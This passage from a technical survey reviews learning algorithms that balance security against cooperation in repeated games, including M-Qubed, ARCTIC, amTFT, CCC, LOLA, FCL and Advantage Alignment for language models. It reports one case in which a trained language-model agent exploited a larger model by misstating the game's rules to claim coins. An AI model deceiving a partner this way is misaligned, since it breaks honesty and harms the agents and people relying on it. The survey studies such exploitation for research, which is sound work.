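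Tit-for-tat is written for a game with an obvious cooperative action. A learning algorithm has to work out how to cooperate, often with a partner who is also learning. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, propose a standard that reduces to three requirements in two-player repeated games:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent in a chosen target class, the average payoff is within ε of what a best response would earn.
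- **Auto-compatibility:** when the algorithm plays a copy of itself, no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other.
- **Safety:** against any opponent at all, the average payoff is at least the security level minus ε.

The algorithm must meet these requirements with high probability after an initial period of exploration. Powers and colleagues exempt this period because early mistakes can be permanent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one opponent might cooperate until the player first defects, and another until the player first *cooperates*, with both defecting forever after that. No player can do as well as possible against both, because its first move will make one of them defect forever.

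They also reject no-regret learning as the standard, although it guarantees at least the security level in the long run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting would always have earned more against the partner's actual moves, so a no-regret player learns to defect. Against tit-for-tat, defecting earns 1/4 a round, while cooperating earns 3/4. The no-regret player misses this gain because it ignores how its moves affect the partner's next ones.

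Optimality has to be restricted to some target class. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, consider partners with whom no mistake is permanent, meaning that if the player settles on one action for good, its long-run average payoff is the same whatever it did earlier. Even so, they prove that in some games every learning algorithm does worse than the best fixed action against at least one such partner. The partner can keep lengthening the time it takes to respond, so the player never learns what an action would eventually earn.

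The proof uses a game in which two players each pick one of $N$ actions, and the player running the algorithm gets 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. With ten actions, every algorithm has some partner against whom it earns at least 0.3 less per round than the best fixed action would. A maximin policy guarantees security against every opponent, but no algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every partner who would cooperate with some fixed action.

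An opponent can also exploit a player's security guarantee, as Powers and colleagues show using Chicken. If a player is certain to get at least its security level in the long run, its opponent's best plan is to go straight every time. The secure player then has to learn to swerve, and gets 1, which still meets the guarantee, while the opponent gets 4. Two algorithms with this guarantee therefore can't be best responses to each other in Chicken.

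The paper's algorithms first try to identify the kind of opponent they face. The simplest version signals its identity by repeating one action and then another. It plays a best response to an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, coordinates with a copy of itself, and falls back on a maximin policy if neither applies. In tests on many kinds of two-player games, this algorithm averaged 0.496 a round with a copy of itself. Two players who used only their maximin policies averaged 0.103, which suggests that pure caution can greatly reduce what both players earn.

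Another version can learn to cooperate with opponents who remember a limited number of past rounds, such as tit-for-tat. It first tries to teach the opponent to accept an outcome that is good for itself and also gives the opponent more than the opponent's security level. If the opponent departs from that outcome, it punishes the opponent by holding them down to that level. If its own average payoff falls below its security level, it returns to a maximin policy. Its guarantee may need a very long exploration period, which grows exponentially with the length of the opponent's memory.

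*Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) sets similar goals for players who can't see their partners' payoffs. A player is secure if its long-run average payoff is at least its security level against any opponent. It coordinates if it comes close to a fair bargain with a specified class of partners in games of shared interest. Cooperation is the same requirement in games of conflicting interest. The fair bargain is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains above their security levels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives each player 3/4.

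They combine the goals in one score. If $\bar u$ is a player's average payoff, $v$ its security level and $b$ its payoff in the fair bargain, its level of compromise is

$$\ell=\frac{\bar u-v+1}{b-v+1}.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent cooperation by both players scores 1, permanent defection by both scores 2/3, and cooperating with a permanent defector scores 1/2. Fairness can be defined in other ways. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) aims to give both players equal gains above their security levels.

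### M-Qubed: optimism with a limit on losses

Crandall and Goodrich's algorithm, M-Qubed, is a form of Q-learning that uses the players' most recent moves as its state. It can therefore learn that defecting now leads its partner to defect next.

M-Qubed starts with the highest possible estimate of each action's value. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, every action in every state starts at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The estimates fall as actions earn less than that, and the algorithm keeps switching to actions with higher estimates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent cooperation is worth 15 and permanent defection is worth 5. If two learners happen to be cooperating when their estimates have fallen to 15, cooperation earns as much as they estimated, so they have a reason to continue.

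The cautious part tracks how far the player's total payoff is below the security level. Until this loss reaches a fixed tolerance $L$, M-Qubed generally plays the action with the highest estimate, or its maximin policy if no estimate exceeds the security level. Once the loss reaches $L$, it plays its maximin policy forever.

Crandall and Goodrich prove that M-Qubed is secure in the long run against any opponent. Before the switch, it has lost less than $L$. The round that triggers the switch can add at most $v$, and the maximin policy loses nothing on average after that. Its expected average payoff after $t$ rounds is therefore at least

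$$v-\frac{L+v}{t},$$

which approaches $v$ as the match gets longer.

This guarantee can be weak in a short match. Crandall and Goodrich tested M-Qubed at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knew its policy but not its random draws. A loss scored 0 and a tie scored 1/2. M-Qubed's average score started close to 0 and took about 3,500 rounds to reach the security level of 1/2. A lower tolerance would limit the damage sooner but leave less time to find a profitable compromise. Because the switch is permanent, bad luck or a slow start can also stop M-Qubed from ever cooperating with a willing partner.

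The proof covers only security, and the evidence for cooperation comes from experiments, mostly in small games lasting 300,000 rounds. When M-Qubed played itself, its level of compromise was close to 1 in nine of ten selected games. The exception required the players to take turns winning, which they learned only when they remembered more than one past round. Starting with random estimates instead of optimistic ones reduced the level of compromise more than any other change the team tried.

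M-Qubed also had the highest average payoff in a tournament of 17 learning algorithms over 12 games, with 0.616 a round against 0.600 for the runner-up. It came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma but averaged only 0.301, where mutual cooperation gave each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2. It came eleventh in a game where the players preferred different ways of coordinating, which favoured algorithms that kept playing for their own best outcome. Crandall and Goodrich had acknowledged in their earlier paper that smarter opponents could bully M-Qubed, although it would still get its security level.

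M-Qubed's loss tolerance hurt it in a second kind of tournament, where algorithms that earned more became more common in each new generation. In randomly generated games where one player's gain was the other's loss, M-Qubed spread at first by beating insecure algorithms. Once mostly secure opponents remained, it repeatedly lost small amounts within its tolerance, and after about 1,000 generations it had died out.

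### Treating cooperation as an investment

Roman and colleagues make the amount at risk depend on how the partner has behaved. Their player acts as if its partner might be one of two types. The first is an adversary who always does as much harm as possible. The second is a reciprocator, who cooperates more in future if the player cooperates with at least some probability $x$, and less if it doesn't. If the player gives the reciprocator a probability of ε, it chooses the policy that maximises

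$$(1-\varepsilon)\,w(\pi)+\varepsilon\,c(\pi),$$

where $w(\pi)$ is the policy's worst-case return and $c(\pi)$ is its return with the reciprocator. This resembles a restricted Nash response, with a reciprocator in place of a model built from an opponent's past play.

If returns lie between 0 and 1, the chosen policy is ε-safe. A maximin policy scores at least $v$ in this formula because a reciprocator can't do more harm than the adversary, so the chosen policy also scores at least $v$. Its worst-case return is lower than its score by $\varepsilon\,(c(\pi)-w(\pi))$, which is at most ε.

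The probability ε also serves as a risk budget. The method, which they call ARCTIC, normally starts with a budget of zero. After each round, it updates the budget using Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule for risking only past winnings. It also caps the budget at 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the changes are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | +1/2 | −1/4 |
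| **Player defects** | +3/4 | 0 |

The earlier work doesn't quite support Roman and colleagues' conclusion that ARCTIC is safe. The proof of ε-safety assumes that total returns lie between 0 and 1, but the player's beliefs cover many rounds. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the simulations, a reciprocator's future cooperation could be worth up to 3/4 × 9 = 6.75. A player who has to cooperate fully to earn it will accept an immediate loss of 1/4 once ε reaches 0.25/6.75, or about 0.037. If the partner then defects, the player loses almost seven times ε.

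However, the damage is limited. The budget falls to about −0.21, and the player defects until the partner's cooperation restores it. The total expected loss over a match stays below 0.25, so the guarantee is about as good as tit-for-tat's.

### How fast can safe cooperation grow?

The main theoretical claim is that a tiny budget can grow into full cooperation, because a player can reinvest what a reciprocator gives back. Let $s$ be the cost of cooperating with a defector, and suppose the player cooperates with probability $\alpha_t$ in round $t$. The partner's response raises the player's payoff by $d\,\alpha_t$ in the next round. If the player always risks its starting budget plus everything it has gained, the paper derives

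$$\alpha_t=\alpha_{t-1}+C\,\alpha_{t-2},\qquad C=\frac{d}{s}.$$

The probability then grows in each round by a factor that approaches

$$\Phi=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4C}}{2}.$$

For $C=1$, this is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Starting from 0.01, the probability would reach 1 after about ten rounds, since $0.01\times1.618^{10}$ is about 1.23. The total loss from building trust would then be the same in a match of 100 rounds as in one of a million.

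The derivation needs some corrections. A budget of 0.01 allows a first cooperation probability of $0.01/s$, which is 0.04 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Setting $C=1$ assumes that the partner gives back what the player risked, but in this game the partner gives back three times as much. The recurrence also leaves out the budget the player uses by cooperating. With that included, each 0.01 used in one round returns as 0.03 in the next, so the budget triples every two rounds, a growth factor of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, per round.

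| Round | Budget before the round | Player's probability of cooperating | Partner's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.08 |

Both players cooperate fully from round 10 onwards, so the estimate of about ten rounds is reasonable after all.

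The table assumes that both players can observe each other's *probabilities*, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that a player with a budget of 0.01 has at most a 4% chance of ever cooperating with a partner who waits for it to go first. Here the partner notices a 4% chance of cooperation, and the player notices a 4% chance in return. Roman and colleagues state the first half of this assumption when they describe a partner who can view intended mixed strategies.

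If the player sees only actual moves, the partner will most likely defect in round 2. The budget is then zero, and neither player has any reason to cooperate again. Small budgets can therefore grow reliably only if players can see each other's intentions or cooperate partially, for example by sharing 4% of a resource. If only two moves are possible, the player needs a budget of 0.25 or a partner willing to go first.

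### What happened in the experiments

Roman and colleagues first simulated ARCTIC in matches of 100 rounds, with 5% of actions replaced by random ones. It soon cooperated with tit-for-tat and with a partner who held the reciprocator belief, but trust between two ARCTIC players grew slowly. Without the random actions, two ARCTIC players with no starting budget would always defect, because neither would give the other anything to invest.

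They then trained neural networks with A3C, a common reinforcement learning method. The baseline network was trained with unmodified A3C. To train a network to act as if its partner would reciprocate, they added the network's reward to the partner's whenever the network had cooperated enough, which gave the partner an incentive to cooperate in return. The "cooperation-promoting" policy always acts this way, while how far ARCTIC does so depends on its budget. The table gives total scores over 100 rounds, averaged over three training runs. The tit-for-tat scores are calculated from the payoffs.

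| Policy | Prisoner's Dilemma, with itself | Prisoner's Dilemma, against a defector | Stag Hunt, with itself | Stag Hunt, against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.01 | 25.00 | 99.53 | 0.13 |
| Cooperation-promoting | 55.21 | 9.89 | 98.66 | 0.34 |
| ARCTIC | 34.12 | 24.82 | 27.02 | 24.85 |
| ARCTIC, starting budget of 1 | 45.35 | 24.64 | 73.36 | 24.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 75 | 24.75 | 100 | 24.75 |

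ARCTIC lost very little to the defector in either game, while the cooperation-promoting policy lost most of its guaranteed 25 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ARCTIC also sometimes cooperated with itself, which the baseline didn't do. In the Stag Hunt, however, two ARCTIC players were so cautious that they scored only about 2 points more than if they had always defected, while two baseline players cooperated almost perfectly.

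A starting budget of 1 raised ARCTIC's score with itself from 27.02 to 73.36 in the Stag Hunt, while losing only another 0.25 against the defector. But a budget of 1 is large in these games, enough to cover the losses from being cheated in four rounds. Tit-for-tat, which needs no training, scored higher than this version in all four columns.

ARCTIC's caution also lowered its partners' scores. In the Stag Hunt, the baseline scored 99.53 when paired with a copy of itself but 78.61 when paired with ARCTIC, which scored 94.31 in those matches.

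Roman and colleagues acknowledge that ARCTIC requires the security level and a definition of cooperation, both of which are harder to establish in larger games. ARCTIC also has no defence against a partner who offers just over 1/4 a round and keeps the rest of the gains, because the budget never falls while the player gets more than its security level.

The tests against a defector don't establish the learned policy's worst-case return. In the simulations, the adversary was a fixed policy that always defected. The adversary in the neural-network tests also scored like a permanent defector, and the paper doesn't report training it to exploit ARCTIC. An exploiter could cooperate for a while to build up the budget, then look for situations where the network keeps cooperating after the budget has fallen. The exact budget rule limits how much an exploiter can gain this way, but the network only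 approximates that rule. Even against the defector, the network lost 0.18 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, when a player with no starting budget should have lost nothing on average.

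## How do learned cooperative policies fare against exploiters?

In published tests, learned cooperative policies lose much less to defectors than policies that always cooperate do, and opponents trained to exploit them often end up cooperating. But most of these opponents pursued their own reward, so the tests are weak evidence about opponents who set out to do harm. In one 2026 experiment, a script that always defects did far more damage than a trained exploiter.

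### Tit-for-tat in video games

A player using tit-for-tat has to know whether its partner cooperated in the last round. That is easy to tell in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a video game cooperation is a long sequence of moves, and no single move is labeled "defect".

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to such games. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), starts by training two kinds of neural network in self-play. Selfish networks maximise their own reward, and cooperative networks maximise the sum of both players' rewards. During a match, amTFT plays the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by cheating. When the partner makes move $a$ in state $s$, amTFT adds

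$$d=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_C).$$

Here $a_C$ is the move the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place, and $Q$ is the partner's expected return if both players cooperate from then on. amTFT estimates the difference by simulating the rest of the game many times with each of the two moves.

Once the total passes a threshold, amTFT plays the selfish policy for $k$ moves and then cooperates again. It chooses $k$ so that the partner loses more than α times what the partner gained, for some α above 1.

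In the test game, Coins, two players collect coins of two colours on a five-by-five board. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table gives average total scores.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | Against the selfish policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 |
| Selfish | 2 | 2 |
| Defects forever after any unexpected move | 2 | 2 |
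| amTFT | 63 | −14 |

The third policy failed because separately trained networks cooperate in slightly different ways, and it treated every difference as defection. amTFT measures what the partner gained, so it can tolerate harmless differences.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a theorem about the incentives of amTFT's partner. If mutual cooperation is sufficiently better for the partner than mutual defection, a fully informed partner maximises its own return by cooperating whenever amTFT does. The theorem does not limit how much amTFT can lose to a partner with other aims. They acknowledge in a footnote that a permanent defector can exploit amTFT infinitely often in an endless game, because amTFT keeps returning to cooperation.

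The Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier shows how much amTFT can lose this way. Cheating gains the partner 1/4, and a round of mutual defection lowers its payoff by 1/2, so one round of punishment is enough if α is below 2. If amTFT has a threshold of zero and faces a permanent defector for 100 rounds, it alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1/4. It earns 12.5 in total, while always defecting would guarantee 25. Tit-for-tat falls only 0.25 short of that guarantee in the same match, because it doesn't cooperate again until the partner does.

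Longer punishments reduce the loss. If each lasts nine rounds, the shortfall falls to 2.5, but an accidental defection then deprives both players of nine rounds of cooperation. The footnote suggests making each punishment harsher than the last. If they lasted 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, amTFT would cooperate with a permanent defector only seven times in 100 rounds, for a shortfall of 1.75.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new agents against frozen policies in Coins. An agent facing the cooperative policy learned to take all the coins. An agent facing amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish players would. The new agent maximised its own reward, so the experiment did not test opponents that deliberately cause harm. The team tried the same test in a version of Pong, but training was unstable.

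### Judging a partner by results

amTFT has to see its partner's moves and simulate their consequences. The same two researchers removed both requirements in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*. Their policy, CCC, plays the cooperative policy while its own average reward is above the threshold

$$T=(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC}+\alpha\,\rho_{CD},$$

and the selfish policy otherwise. $\rho_{CC}$ is the reward rate it would get if both players cooperated, and $\rho_{CD}$ is the rate it would get by cooperating with a defector. α is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the policy is.

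In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $\rho_{CC}$ is 3/4 and $\rho_{CD}$ is 0. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.7125, so a partner can defect in just under 5% of rounds without punishment. The partner could also cooperate for 1,000 rounds and then defect about 50 times in a row before CCC responds. Earlier gains offset these losses, so CCC's average stays far above the security level of 1/4.

CCC lacks a similar guarantee in other games because its fallback is one player's policy from a Nash equilibrium, which may not be a maximin policy.

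Random rewards can also make defection harder to detect. In the Pong game, a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so two cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth. A riskier version replaces the certain loss of 2 with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. The average loss is the same, but a policy that judges its partner by results may take a long time to notice that the partner is defecting. The table shows losses to a defector relative to what a selfish policy gets against the same defector.

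| Policy | Pong: score with a copy | Pong: loss to defector | Risky Pong: score with a copy | Risky Pong: loss to defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0 | 18.4 | −0.7 | 23.6 |
| CCC | 0 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 12.2 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | 5.2 | −3.6 | 3.1 |

In risky Pong, CCC's partners earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating, so CCC no longer gave them a reason to cooperate. amTFT still did, because it evaluates moves by their expected consequences, which bad luck doesn't affect. These tests used fixed cooperators and defectors, so they don't show what an exploiter could learn to do to CCC.

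The figures for amTFT in ordinary Pong are also uncertain. Lerer and Peysakhovich's summary of their earlier tournament gives a loss of 1 point to a defector, but the full results in the same paper imply a loss of 4 points.

### Shaping how the partner learns

amTFT and CCC have built-in rules for when to retaliate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that has no such rules and no explicit test for defection. Reciprocity emerges during training because each learner takes into account how its own policy affects what the other learns.

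Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the players' expected returns. An ordinary learner changes $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, as if the other policy were fixed. A LOLA learner assumes that the other player is about to take a learning step of its own, and tries to increase

$$V_1\bigl(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\bigr),$$

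where η is the size of that step. The learner can raise this quantity by changing the direction in which the other player learns. For example, if it becomes more likely to defect after being cheated, cheating pays less and the other player learns to cheat less.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA learners mostly arrived at tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also report that an opponent gained nothing by anticipating LOLA's own learning. In a tournament of learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average return in this game.

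These results concern opponents that learn during play in particular ways, so they do not test LOLA's final policy against a worst-case opponent. LOLA's learning rule also assumes that the opponent improves its policy in small steps. A permanent defector never updates its policy, so LOLA has no learning to shape.

### Punishment that hurts the punisher

*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) took a more formal approach. Its algorithm, FCL, stores estimates in tables instead of a neural network. It learns a cooperative policy, a policy for punishing each of the other players, and the most each player could gain by defecting. All players see each other's actions and rewards. They also share a schedule of when to explore, so FCL can distinguish exploration from deliberate defection.

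After a defection, the other players hold the defector to the lowest return they can for

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{V_d-V_c}{V_c-V_r}\right\rceil$$

rounds of the game. $V_d$ is the defector's return from cheating, $V_c$ its return from cooperating, and $V_r$ its return under punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is (1 − 3/4)/(3/4 − 1/4) = 1/2, which rounds up to one round. In their experiments, Jacq and colleagues added an extra round because it made FCL more robust.

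Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL) is provably a learning equilibrium in repeated symmetric games, which means that if everyone else uses FCL, no single player can earn more in the long run by using a different learning algorithm. The proof does not cover two players who defect together, and it limits what a deviating player can gain but not what an FCL player can lose.

That difference matters in Chicken, where FCL has the same problem as tit-for-tat against an opponent who always goes straight. Once it has finished learning, an FCL player gets 1 for swerving, then nothing while it punishes the opponent. Even if it punishes for only one round at a time, it earns at most 50 of the 100 points it could have guaranteed over 100 rounds. With the extra round of punishment, it earns at most 34. The theorem still holds, because the opponent also does worse than it would by cooperating, but the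 FCL player is far from secure.

Jacq and colleagues tested FCL against two kinds of selfish learner in small matrix and grid games. Neither kind earned more than an FCL player would have in its place. This result supports the theorem but doesn't measure FCL's losses.

### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Unlike networks that start from random settings, large language models have, in a sense, experienced social norms, because they learn from human writing and are then trained further in how to behave. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds, to test whether this background keeps the models cooperative when they learn to maximise reward.

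The first game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each player 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompts label the actions A and B and omit the game's name, since the models' training data probably includes discussions of it.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know both sets of values. Each player states how many of each item it wants to keep. If the claims $p_a$ and $p_b$ exceed the quantity $q$, the items are divided in proportion to the claims, so player $a$ receives

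$$q\,\frac{p_a}{\max(q,\;p_a+p_b)}.$$

Trust-and-Split uses the same rule for ten coins but adds private information and conversation. Each player gets a rock-paper-scissors hand that the other can't see. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, make their claims, and then see each other's hands. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the winner, they earn 100 points together, or 50 each on average over many rounds.

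Assuming nobody can claim more than ten coins, the security level of Trust-and-Split is 27.5 a round. A player who always claims all ten coins gets at least five, whatever the other player does, and an opponent who claims all ten holds any player to at most five. A coin is worth 5.5 on average, so five coins are worth 27.5 on average. Claiming everything is therefore a maximin policy. By the same reasoning, the security level of Split No-Comm is half the total value, or 82.5.

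Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, with each copy maximising its own reward. The training method, multi-agent GRPO, compares each game's return with those of other games that started from the same random conditions, and makes the choices from better games more likely. Models from every family ended up greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earned more than mutual defectors at first, but their earnings gradually fell to that level. In Trust-and-Split, they described their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins.

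These greedy policies are close to maximin, so ordinary training made the models secure in these games. But in Trust-and-Split, two greedy players together earn only 55 of a possible 100 points a round.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method descended from LOLA and developed for small networks, to get language models to cooperate without making them easy to exploit. LOLA itself is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

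Training uses each player's *advantage*, which is how much better things went for the player after a move than they would have on average. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the player's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term and weights the first player's move in round $t$ by

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k.$$

$A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two players' advantages, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the player itself has done recently. Training favours moves that help the partner if the player has been doing well, and moves that hurt the partner if it has been doing badly.

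Suppose a generous move leaves the player worse off by 1 and the partner better off by 3, and that βγ is 1. After a good record of +2, the move gets a weight of −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training encourages it. After a bad record of −2, the weight is −1 − 3 × 2 = −7, so training discourages it. The model therefore learns something like tit-for-tat without any programmed test for defection. Training needs the partner's rewards to calculate the advantages, but the finished policy runs without them.

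Half the training games were against earlier versions of the model. Without these older opponents, the models became greedy in Split No-Comm. They became greedy in all three games when trained with the older opponents but without the extra term.

The table gives average returns per round for agents built from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The greedy opponent was a fixed rule in Split No-Comm and a trained model in Trust-and-Split.

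| | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Security level | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent against greedy opponent | 82.0 | 26.2 |
| Cooperative agent against greedy opponent | 68.3 | 17.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a permanent defector, they lost the first round and then defected, much like tit-for-tat. They were less fair to unconditional cooperators in the other games. In Trust-and-Split, for example, they took 44.9 a round and left the cooperator 37.1.

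The averages also include failed training runs. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Greedy agents can't lose much to a greedy opponent, so including them makes the average loss slightly smaller than it was for the cooperative agents.

Piche and colleagues also prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, which worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. Their training method did not transfer easily to Olmo 3 7B, where all three runs with the same settings broke down and produced malformed text.

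### Training a new agent against the frozen model

Piche and colleagues then trained new Qwen agents against frozen opponents in Trust-and-Split. The first opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit it, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. The agent sometimes did this by misstating the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also with little reasoning, had a similar result.

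New agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. Piche and colleagues conclude that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can't exploit these policies. The result, averaged over eight runs, is good evidence that cooperating with them earns more reward than the forms of cheating the new agents found during training.

These exploiters maximised their own reward, so the results are weaker evidence about the worst case. Suppose an exploiter with the losing hand convinces its partner that it has the winning one, and the partner gives up all ten coins. The exploiter gains 10 points, but the partner loses 100. An exploiter maximising its own reward will avoid this lie if it endangers later cooperation, while one rewarded for doing harm would gain ten times as much from it.

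The greedy opponents therefore give a better lower bound on the shortfall than the trained exploiters. In Trust-and-Split, that bound is 27.5 − 26.2 = 1.3 points a round, though this is about the same size as the variation between runs. The security level provides a definition of a worst-case guarantee, which Piche and colleagues say is not straightforward to define in general-sum games. The security level is easy to calculate for these games, but it is hard to find the opponent that does the most damage to a language model, especially when the opponent can say anything.

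### Free-riders who ignore punishment

An opponent can also exploit a cooperative group. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studies six agents that share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, one unit is available, and each agent either claims it or yields. A single claimant gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is destroyed and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

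A free-rider who always claims gets the whole unit if the others always yield. If one other agent also claims, each of the two gets $(1-c)/2$. Claiming therefore helps the second agent and reduces the free-rider's take, but it destroys a fraction $c$ of the unit. With $c=0.9$, the free-rider's take falls from 1 to 0.05, and the second agent also gets only 0.05.

Savcı trained neural networks to observe how often others claim and to contest when necessary. One set trained against a fixed free-rider that always claims, and another against a growing league of learned free-riders. Savcı then froze each policy and trained a new free-rider to maximise its own total against that policy.

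The score is the free-rider's share of everything the agents received, divided by a fair share of one sixth. A score of 1 is fair, and a score of 6 means the free-rider took everything. The last column comes from a separate set of league runs and uses a script that always claims.

| Fraction destroyed | Fixed-opponent training, trained free-rider | League training, trained free-rider | League training, always-claim script |
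|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

Against the trained free-rider, the league policy was safest when contention destroyed 90% of a unit. The result was the opposite against the always-claim script, which took about 65% of what the agents received, compared with 20% for the trained free-rider.

The trained free-rider had learned that claiming led to punishment, so it hardly claimed until the last quarter of the game, when there was little time left to punish it. The script kept claiming regardless. Savcı describes the league policy's protection as deterrence rather than immunity. An evaluation that used only trained exploiters would have missed this weakness, which the much simpler script exposed.

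Savcı also trained groups of free-riders that shared a policy, after preparing the cooperators for up to four free-riders at once. A lone free-rider scored between 1.13 and 1.60 times its fair share, while groups of two scored at most 1.11 times theirs and groups of three at most 1.07 times.

The score doesn't show that the cooperators were well protected, because it ignores how much of the resource was destroyed. If all six agents claim every unit and $c=0.9$, the score is 1, but each agent gets only a tenth of what it could have had. With a lone trained free-rider, the league teams still received 83% to 96% of the resource, but the coalition results don't include this figure. Measuring security would require the cooperators' actual returns against free-riders rewarded for lowering them.

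Larger teams were also more vulnerable. When Savcı put the policy trained for six agents into a team of 24, a lone free-rider scored 8.8 at $c=0.9$. One free-rider has less effect on a large group's behaviour, so the cooperators took longer to notice it.

### When players disagree about what is fair

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all the ways of cooperating in a game are interchangeable, so the players never have to agree on one. But people often prefer different cooperative outcomes. A policy that recognises only one of these outcomes may treat a partner who has a different idea of fairness as a defector.

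*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) finds that policies flexible enough to accept another player's idea of fairness can cooperate with more partners, but those partners can also push them into accepting worse terms.

For example, suppose two players repeatedly choose between plans A and B. If both choose A, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. If they take turns getting their preferred plan, each averages 2. The table shows the first player's long-run average under two policies.

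| First player's policy | Partner willing to take turns | Partner always chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes turns and refuses other terms | 2 | 0 |
| Takes turns but eventually gives in | 2 | 1 |

Against a partner who always insists on B, the flexible policy earns 1 and the inflexible policy earns 0. But a self-interested partner who knows it is facing the flexible policy will also insist on B, because this earns the partner 3 instead of 2, and the flexible policy again earns 1. Against the inflexible policy, the same partner will take turns, because insisting would earn the partner nothing, and the inflexible policy earns 2.

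The shortfall doesn't capture this kind of exploitation. The first player can guarantee its security level of 3/4 by choosing A a quarter of the time, and the flexible player gets more than that, 1, even when its partner takes advantage of it. An exploiter rewarded for its own return would find this weakness by learning to insist on B. An exploiter rewarded only for harm would try to make the players choose differently, so a developer who cares about both fair terms and security needs to train both kinds of exploiter.

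## What does the worst case mean when all players share a goal?

A player in a social dilemma can protect itself by defecting, but when a task requires two players, a player often has no way to protect itself. If its partner refuses to help, every policy earns the same return, so the worst-case return can't be used to compare policies.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both earn 1 if they match on A, 0.6 if they match on B, and nothing if they differ. The second player can also sabotage the task, which leaves both with nothing. If the first player chooses A with probability $p$, their expected return is $p$ when the second plays A, $0.6(1-p)$ when the second plays B, and 0 when the second sabotages. The worst-case return is therefore 0 for every $p$. The security level is also 0, so every policy is maximin and has no shortfall.

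### Minimax regret

One way out is to compare policies by their regret instead of their return. With partner $\sigma$, the regret of policy $\pi$ is

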